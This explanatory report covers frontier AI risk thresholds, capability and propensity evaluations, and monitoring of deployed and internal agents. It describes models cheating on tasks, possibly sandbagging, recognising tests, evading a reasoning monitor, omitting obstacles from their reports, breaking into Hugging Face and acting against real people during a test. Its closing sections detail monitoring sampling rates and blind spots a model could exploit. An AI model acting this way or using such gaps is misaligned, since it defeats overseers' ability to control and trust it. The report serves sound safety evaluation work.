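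They illustrate a pair with fictional numbers. If a model solves 60 per cent of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the developer must protect it at a specified security level to keep the yearly chance of 500 million dollars in damage below 1 per cent. The link between score and damage is invented, but Murray and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 solved between 55 and 60 per cent of Cybench before the end of 2025. A developer that had adopted the fictional rule when it appeared, in February 2025, would have had well under a year to get its security ready.

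Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. If the developer can't reach the required KCI, it must pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues expect this to matter in practice, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks, and a developer that can't improve its safeguards can only limit its model's capability.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people make 20 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, and that each succeeds with a probability of 0.1 per cent. That gives 0.02 expected successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If a developer then releases a model that multiplies the chance of success by 5, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, an increase of 0.08. If the tolerated increase is 0.01 a year, or one extra successful attack per century, the safeguards may let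 through only an eighth of the attempts to get the model's help, so they must block at least 87.5 per cent.

In general, for N attempts a year, an unaided success probability p, a multiplier m and a tolerated addition T:

**share to block = 1 − T ÷ (N × p × (m − 1))**

If the result is zero or negative, the developer needs no safeguards to stay within the tolerance. With a multiplier of 10, the model adds 0.18 attacks a year and the safeguards must block 94.4 per cent.

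Suppose experts have also judged which test score goes with which multiplier. The developer can then write down its pairs of thresholds:

| Test score (KRI) | Multiplier | Attacks added per year without safeguards | Share to block (KCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.01 | none |
| 40% | 3 | 0.04 | 75% |
| 60% | 5 | 0.08 | 87.5% |
| 80% | 10 | 0.18 | 94.4% |

The calculation can also start from the safeguards. If the developer's best safeguards block only 80 per cent of attempts, the tolerance allows a multiplier of up to 3.5. A model that scores 60 per cent is then too dangerous to release, and under the rule of Campos and colleagues, the developer has to pause work on it until better safeguards are available.

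The example assumes that each attacker asks for help once and, if blocked, carries on without it, but real attackers can ask again. If a filter blocks each request with a probability of 87.5 per cent and an attacker makes five independent requests, the chance that it blocks all five is 0.875⁵, or about 51 per cent. Almost half of the attackers then get help, and the model adds about 0.039 attacks a year, nearly four times the tolerance. To deny help to 87.5 per cent of such attackers, the filter would have to block about 97.4 per cent of requests. A developer that reports a blocking rate should therefore say whether it counts requests or people.

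### How much depends on guesses

The tolerance is a choice, and the other inputs are estimates of uneven quality. A developer can get some evidence about the multiplier by comparing people who use the model with people who don't, but must still guess how far the result applies to a real attack. For an attack that has rarely or never happened, the number of attempts and the unaided chance of success are mostly guesswork.

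Changing one input at a time in the invented example gives these results:

| Change | Attacks added per year | Share to block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 87.5% |
| Multiplier of 2 instead of 5 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 5 attempts a year instead of 20 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 40 attempts a year instead of 20 | 0.16 | 93.8% |
| Unaided success of 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 0.008 | none |
| Unaided success of 1% instead of 0.1% | 0.8 | 98.8% |
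| Tolerance of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 0.08 | 98.8% |

Errors in the inputs also compound. With 10 attempts, an unaided success rate of 0.05 per cent and a multiplier of 2, the model adds 0.005 attacks a year and needs no safeguards. With 40 attempts, a success rate of 0.2 per cent and a multiplier of 10, it adds 0.72 attacks a year and the safeguards must block 98.6 per cent. The added risk differs by a factor of 144, although none of these inputs is unreasonably far from the original ones.

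Percentages near the top of the scale are easy to misread. To go from stopping 87.5 per cent of attempts to stopping 94.4 per cent, safeguards have to cut the share that get through by more than half, from 12.5 to 5.6 per cent, even though the improvement looks small.

Even blocking every request can fail to keep the added risk within the limit if news of the model encourages more people to attempt an attack. Suppose the number of attempts doubles to 40. If the safeguards block everyone and all 40 go ahead unaided, they cause 0.04 expected attacks a year, which is 0.02 more than before the release and twice the tolerated addition. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from their chance of success, which at least makes this effect visible.

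### What the EU Code accepts

The EU's Code of Practice includes similar steps. Signatories model each systemic risk under Measure 3.3 and estimate its probability and severity under Measure 3.4. The main difference is the form of the estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that signatories may give a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and that the estimate may be wholly qualitative. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines an unlikely event with a high impact.

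A signatory could therefore describe the invented attack as unlikely and severe without estimating how many people attempt it. This would satisfy the format but give very little help in choosing safeguards. Increases of 0.08 and 0.18 attacks a year could both count as "unlikely", although the larger increase requires safeguards more than twice as effective.

The flexibility is sensible because the Code also covers harmful manipulation, where even the unit of harm is disputable, and a compulsory number might be worse than an honest description. But the flexibility may shrink over time. In the Code's safety chapter, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If numerical modelling becomes the state of the art for cyberattacks, signatories will find it harder to defend purely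 qualitative descriptions.

### Why aviation has a number and AI doesn't

In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may occur at most once per billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The Federal Aviation Administration set this limit, not the manufacturers. Ziosi and colleagues also describe the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

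Engineers can estimate how often a new aircraft will be lost by combining the failure rates of its parts, without flying it for a billion hours. In a simplified case, an aircraft is lost only if three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. The aircraft would then be lost once in a billion hours, and a manufacturer can test each system for long enough to confirm its rate.

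AI developers can't yet do the equivalent. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes aviation's success to empirical data and well-understood ways of failing. AI has little historical data, it may fail in unprecedented ways, and the harm depends on how people and institutions react. Misuse adds a further difficulty, because the multiplication above only works if the failures are independent, and an attacker who fails at one step will look for another way in.

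So developers mostly use capability thresholds, like the risk tiers of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Forum compares four kinds of threshold:

- **Compute:** the computing power used in training. It is easy to measure, but a poor guide to danger, so it works best as a first filter.
- **Capability:** what the model can do. Developers can test it, but it leaves out much of the context in which people use the model.
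- **Outcome:** a harm the developer regards as intolerable, with scenarios for how someone might use the model to cause it. The developer tests whether its model uniquely enables one of them.
- **Risk:** the probability and size of the harm. It is the most direct measure and the hardest to estimate.

The Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, and accepts that risk thresholds could offer a more direct basis for decisions once there are robust ways to estimate risk. Its technical reasons for this position are good. It also mentions that a risk threshold would require difficult discussions about values. Somebody would have to state how many deaths per year are acceptable. Better data won't remove that obstacle, and a company has an obvious interest in not stating the number itself.

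### What risk modelling can't yet do

Ziosi and colleagues treat risk modelling for frontier AI as a young field. Its most basic problem is that models cover only some of the possible scenarios. Murray and colleagues began with 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, and modelled nine scenarios. They favoured kinds of attack that had happened before, which is reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months. But the total for nine familiar attacks omits the rest of cyber risk, including any entirely new kind of attack.

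Loss of control is even harder to model, because there are no past disasters to learn from and, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no baseline without AI. The formula in the worked example fails here, since multiplying an unaided probability of zero by 5 still gives zero. A modeller would have to estimate the whole probability directly, with almost nothing to check the estimate against.

A developer can estimate each risk well and still not know whether the model as a whole is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks rarely explain how to add up several risks, which may range from financial losses to deaths and violated rights. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For the risks in the worked example, one should probably be enough, because a lower risk of fraud doesn't reduce the harm a nerve agent could do.

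A moving baseline can also hide growing risk. Many developers estimate only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline, and some use their own previous model or a competitor's as the baseline. Suppose each of ten successive models adds 0.009 attacks a year compared with its predecessor. Each stays under a limit of 0.01, but together they add 0.09. A developer can avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline, such as the world before any of the ten models existed.

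### Are the numbers spurious?

Given these gaps, a critic could reasonably say that a figure such as 87.5 per cent only makes a guess look like science. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. In the cyber models, one of the nine human experts gave an estimate three times lower than the value without AI, apparently having ignored that value, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. Human and simulated experts' estimates of how much AI raises the total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

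In the invented example, an error by a factor of ten in either direction would change the safeguards required. An addition of 0.008 attacks a year would require none, while an addition of 0.8 would require blocking 98.8 per cent.

Supporters of numbers reply that capability thresholds rest on the same guesses but leave them unstated. Suppose a developer decides to release a model once its safeguards block 90 per cent of attempts. With the invented figures, it accepts 0.008 extra attacks a year if the multiplier is 5, and 0.018 if the multiplier is 10. Either way, it has made a decision about risk, but outsiders can't tell how much risk it has accepted. Campos and colleagues make the same complaint about developers that reveal their tolerance only through their choice of safeguards. The wording of capability thresholds can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*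 (2025) criticises one framework because its thresholds depend on "material uplift", a term the framework doesn't define.

This reply seems right, but it shows only that both approaches involve guessing, not that anyone guesses well. Murray and colleagues add that numbers can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses stay flat, somebody has to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is consistent with almost any result. In a small check, they also secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer and used probabilities for the case without AI, where there was a history to draw on.

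The argument from testing works well for common crimes such as ransomware but badly for catastrophes. In the worked example, the unprotected model raises the expected number of attacks from 0.02 to 0.1 a year. The probability of ten years without an attack would be about 82 per cent at the lower rate and 37 per cent at the higher one. A decade without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the model was harmless, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

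The numbers are still useful when they lead to the same decision across the whole plausible range. If experts estimate the added risk at between 0.08 and 0.8 attacks a year, the safeguards must block between 87.5 and 98.8 per cent of them, depending on the estimate. A developer whose safeguards block 80 per cent should not release the model, whichever expert is right. If its safeguards block 95 per cent, the decision depends on which expert is right, and calculation cannot settle that. For now, it is probably best to keep capability thresholds as the trigger for action and publish the estimates behind them as ranges, so that outsiders can see which guess a release depends on.

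## Measuring what a model can do and tends to do

Developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, so most of their tests measure what a model can do. Fewer tests measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Developers need both. If a model would break into a bank only when a criminal told it to, the developer has to keep criminals from using that ability. A model that would do it without being asked is dangerous even when only the developer's own staff use it.

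Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital or help someone make a real weapon, so they score it on safer, easier substitutes. These reflect the danger much better in some risk areas than in others.

### Cyberattacks

Testers can imitate a cyberattack more closely than any other catastrophic risk, because they can build a network, have a model attack it and see whether it gets in. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built a series of such networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

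In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the increase, though the later version also solved a second range that no model had solved before.

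AISI also estimates how fast this ability is growing, using a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For cyber tasks, AISI prefers a stricter success rate of 80 per cent. At that rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

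In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At the slower pace the horizon grows almost threefold in a year, and at the faster one almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one earlier model is left out, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. However, AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and that check would not reveal an error in the human times for the longest tasks.

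The Last Ones had no defenders, and the scoring did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. The range took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

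On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved the cybersecurity simulation Zero Energy in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, then two weeks old, succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars. Success in 12 of 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 78 per cent, but an attacker could afford to repeat a failed run at that price.

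The caveats matter. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The range had automated protection but no security staff.
- One Windows security feature was off.
- The network was small, with no real users or cloud identity services.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems directly, without first breaking in from outside.

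The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' ability, since a larger budget or a human guide could only help them. It is less apt for the danger to a company that has a security team and whose attackers start outside the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

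Irregular, an outside evaluator, comes closer to real targets by testing models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |

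Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The labels are evidently a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model that fails at one level will fail at the next. Astra still did far better than Sol on both sets of tests, which together track the danger reasonably well up to the point where human defenders would step in.

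### Elicitation, and why a low score proves less than a high one

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability. The tester can give the model more attempts, more computing power, better tools or a better harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its memory.

Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a neutral harness and 99.9 per cent with a specialised one.

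If a model succeeds at a task without cheating or having seen the answer in training, it can do the task. A failure is weaker evidence, because the tester may not have tried hard enough to bring out the ability. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. A model with the ability passes the test 60 per cent of the time, and a model without it always fails. If the model passes, it has the ability. If it fails, the probability that it has the ability is still 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 per cent. If better elicitation raised the pass rate for models with the ability from 60 to 90 per cent, that probability would fall to about 9 per cent.

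Testers sometimes have a good reason to limit a model during a test. When AISI estimates time horizons, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and recent models were still improving at that limit. The capped score is useful for tracking a trend, but a developer that wants to know whether its model has reached a risk tier needs the uncapped score, and even that may be too low.

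### Biological and chemical weapons

Testers have to measure a model's ability to help make a weapon indirectly, because they can't let it make one. They can ask it biology questions, which are easy to run and score, but correct answers are only weak evidence that the model could help someone carry out a successful experiment. An uplift study provides more direct evidence by giving novices a harmless task, letting some of them use a model, and comparing how well they do with and without it.

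A randomized trial of 153 people, published in February 2026, found no statistically significant benefit on its primary measure. This is useful evidence against the claim that any chatbot can turn any novice into a biologist, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect. In a hypothetical trial with 75 people in each group, 4 might succeed without a model and 8 with one. The success rate would have doubled, but a gap of that size can easily arise by chance, so the researchers would have to report a null result. In the previous section's worked example, a doubling was enough to require safeguards that block half of all attempts.

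The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its null result can't show that current models are harmless. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026. Careful laboratory studies take time, and developers now replace their models every few months. A trial with novices also can't show how much a model helps a trained biologist, and expert users matter most for the novel weapons that OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper tiers cover.

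For current models, outsiders depend mainly on the developers' own tests. OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at High for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model's scores fell slightly on High-level biology tests and rose slightly on Critical-level ones. He worries that the model may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. The slight fall could just as well be noise or a side effect of training, and the scores alone can't show which. Of the four areas, biology probably has the widest gap between what testers can easily score and what people fear.

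### AI research

If AI models speed up the development of their successors, every other dangerous ability may arrive sooner than developers have planned for. Developers measure this speed-up by the tasks models complete, the share of research they do and the resulting pace of progress.

OpenAI's agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varies widely by type of task, from 79 per cent for watching over training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that runs and serves models. OpenAI warns that employees may also have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate understates the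 improvement.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in their judgement could affect every month's figure. The index also counts work without measuring how much faster the company progresses. If Claude leads a thousand small experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run, its share rises a lot, but progress may hardly change.

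Pace is more closely tied to the danger, and Anthropic tests it directly by asking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was real, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR used one of the private indicators to calculate a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

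METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the credit is divided in the simplest way, AI alone would have sped up the rise by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.4. That range includes a threshold of 2, so the data don't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

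Experts who have read the evidence disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't easily judge between them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions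 make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster.

Saying that the pace of progress has doubled because an index rises twice as fast also assumes that each point stands for the same amount of progress. Nobody has shown that a step from 150 to 151 represents as much progress as one from 130 to 131.

Asking staff how much AI speeds up their work doesn't help much. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even if they are right, a project that spends half its time waiting for training runs would finish only about 1.8 times as fast. Their estimates are also open to doubt. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that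 a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions badly.

A more basic objection is that tests favour work a computer can check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models achieve in real research. The figures partly support him. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the company's 2-to-4-hour tasks, while METR's newest benchmark estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about one working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information). METR's own testing also supports his argument. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable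 Tasks*). Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee.

These results are strong evidence against models already being able to run a laboratory alone. They are weaker evidence against a twofold acceleration, because people can supply the judgement while models do the checkable work. OpenAI's specialists describe roughly that arrangement, saying the main ideas behind its Astra models still came mostly from humans.

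### Loss of control

To assess the risk of loss of control, testers need to know whether a model would evade its developer and whether it could. OpenAI built a propensity test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

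That is a big improvement on the behaviour that caused the incident. But a developer that knows about a failure can train a model to avoid it without fixing related ones, and a test of the same failure won't show whether the related ones remain. Finding no violations also doesn't rule out rare ones, especially in a small test. After 100 cases without a violation, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent.

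Another reason propensity is harder to measure than capability is that the measured rate depends on which situations the tester includes. With more effort, a tester measuring capability gets closer to the best a model can do, but a tester measuring propensity has to guess which pressures matter. A model might respect its limits in a thousand ordinary tasks and ignore them under a deadline, or when the only way to finish is to break a rule.

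AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and had resumed most testing by October. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is clearly safer but prevents evaluators from seeing what an agent would do if it could reach the outside world.

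Tests for enabling capabilities avoid some of these difficulties. They measure abilities that a model would need to escape control, such as hiding its intentions from a monitor. If the model lacks them, the developer has a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on how the model is inclined to behave. This reason is getting weaker. OpenAI's published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, show that in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. As enabling capabilities grow, the case for safety has to rely more on propensity tests, which are less reliable.

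### When a test reaches its ceiling

A test stops distinguishing between models once they solve nearly everything in it. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's cyber tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so the results set almost no upper limit on its time horizon. METR had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May 2026, METR said that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

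METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months. At that rate, models' horizon would catch up with tasks four times its present length in only about seven months, and Zero Energy alone took five months to build.

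A hard test can also give too little warning. Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the Astra models solved it every time, so a developer that counted only complete solutions would have seen no sign of danger before the Astra results. The Last Ones gave more warning because AISI also counted steps, and an average of 16 out of 32 showed that models were getting close before any had finished. Partial scores like these are worth having for monitoring, even when they look untidy.

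### When the scoring decides the result

METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress.

Suppose that in ten runs of one task, a model succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40 per cent. If the tester leaves out the runs with cheating, it is 4 out of 7, or 57 per cent, and if the tester counts them as successes, it is 70 per cent. The model therefore meets a 50 per cent standard under the second and third methods but not under the first.

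Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do the work. It is a bad rule for judging danger, because a model that finds an unauthorised way to a high score has shown some ingenuity and a willingness to ignore the rules. The model may also have been able to do the task without cheating, in which case the lowest figure is too low. A tester who publishes only one number hides this information, whereas publishing all three figures with the rate of cheating would let readers use whichever fits their question.

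### When a model recognises the test

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and may then behave differently. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model can look safer than it is because it behaves better during a propensity test, or less capable than it is because it holds back during a capability test.

The distortion can be large even when a model does not recognise every test. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of test cases as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it takes for real. The tester would measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent, but the rate would be 10 per cent in ordinary use, where the model takes every case for real.

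Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test or is deliberately underperforming. In 2025, METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for these signs. It concluded that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, and it found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI's answers to a list of questions gave METR further confidence that the results were not misleading. Reviewing the reasoning was sensible, but it works only if the reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that testers can rely on this less than they could in 2025.

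thezvi concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume future Astra models always know when they are in a test. The evidence doesn't go quite that far, since more signs of recognition needn't mean that the model recognises every test or acts differently when it does. But the assumption is prudent for good behaviour in a propensity test, which a model that recognises the test could produce for that reason alone. It matters much less for Zero Energy, where the models succeeded, because recognising a test doesn't give a model the ability to pass it.

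## Measuring use, behaviour in operation and the working of safeguards

Since models can recognise tests, developers also need to monitor them in use. They track what people ask a model to do, what it does as an agent, and whether the safeguards stop what they should. Dangerous events are extremely rare among billions of harmless ones, so developers can easily miss them or lose them among false alarms.

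### What the EU Code requires

Under Measure 3.5 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), post-market monitoring informs decisions about acceptable risk and updates to the Model Report. Through this monitoring, signatories also use their best efforts to collect information for forecasting when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

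Signatories must gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, effects and "affordances" (roughly, the tools and access it has). A signatory that runs its own chatbot or coding tool on the model must monitor the model there too. The measure lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account, but they need not adopt every one.

| Source of information | Methods in Measure 3.5 | What they can detect |
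|---|---|---|
| People affected | User feedback; reporting channels, which may be anonymous; incident forms; frequent dialogue with stakeholders | Harm that somebody notices and connects with the model |
| People looking for faults | Bug bounties; community evaluations and leaderboards; support for independent research | Weak safeguards and unexpected abilities |
| Traces of misuse | Watching code repositories, known malware, forums and social media; collecting information on breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow | Misuse that has already had some result |
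| Records of the model at work | Privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis; monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning | Suspicious requests, patterns and plans, sometimes before any harm |

Victims of fraud may well report it, but someone secretly building a weapon won't report themselves. A researcher who gets past a safeguard shows that it can fail, but not how often it does. Malware on a public forum is good evidence of misuse, though by then someone has already written it. Records of the model in operation offer the best hope of an early warning, and they are also the most intrusive of these sources to collect.

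Other parts of the Code apply before release, but companies' own frameworks differ in scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both the Californian and the EU rules, covers models deployed externally, but covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. Much of the internal monitoring described below therefore depends on what companies choose to do.

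### Watching users

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or trained to recognise particular violations of the company's rules. Several can monitor one conversation at once, and people review some of the results.

A change in the number of blocked requests is hard to interpret. If the number doubles, twice as many people may be attempting misuse, or the developer may have made its classifier stricter. The developer can tell these apart by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of conversations.

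The number of banned accounts is also almost useless as a measure of catastrophic risk, because a user can lose an account for breaking any of several policies. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but the policies it enforces include one on supported regions.

Case studies are more useful for risk modelling than counts of bans. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) follows groups of malicious users from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of their operations. But it includes only the cases Anthropic found, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them.

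Some misuse is visible only across many requests. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, summarises Anthropic's argument that a hacking campaign or weapons project may consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic has also seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or key against that same customer, and caught several of these attackers only by comparing requests over time.

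### Watching agents inside the company

An agent can do damage in training, in a test or while working for the developer's own staff. Anthropic monitors much of its staff's use with other models, which read records after the event. These were the main sampling rates in its August report, as quoted by thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
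|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Answer only | 100% |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Answer only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful tool calls, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and answer | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and answer | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and answer | 0.02%, not consistently |

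Sampling riskier actions more heavily makes sense. If an agent makes ten impactful tool calls and the monitor samples each independently at 25 per cent, the chance that it reads at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. At a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance is only about 18 per cent even after 100 calls. rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent.

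thezvi objects that the system leaves steps without tool calls largely unwatched, although a model could use them to plan, and he would give every output some random chance of review. Anthropic's 0.02 per cent sample goes a little way towards this. But at that rate, the monitor has only a 2 per cent chance of reading any of 100 steps, which is too low to deter or detect much.

Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps in the monitoring, and that there are simple ways to disable it. When the company asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not name these. That is only mildly reassuring, because a model that intended to exploit a weakness would have a reason not to mention it.

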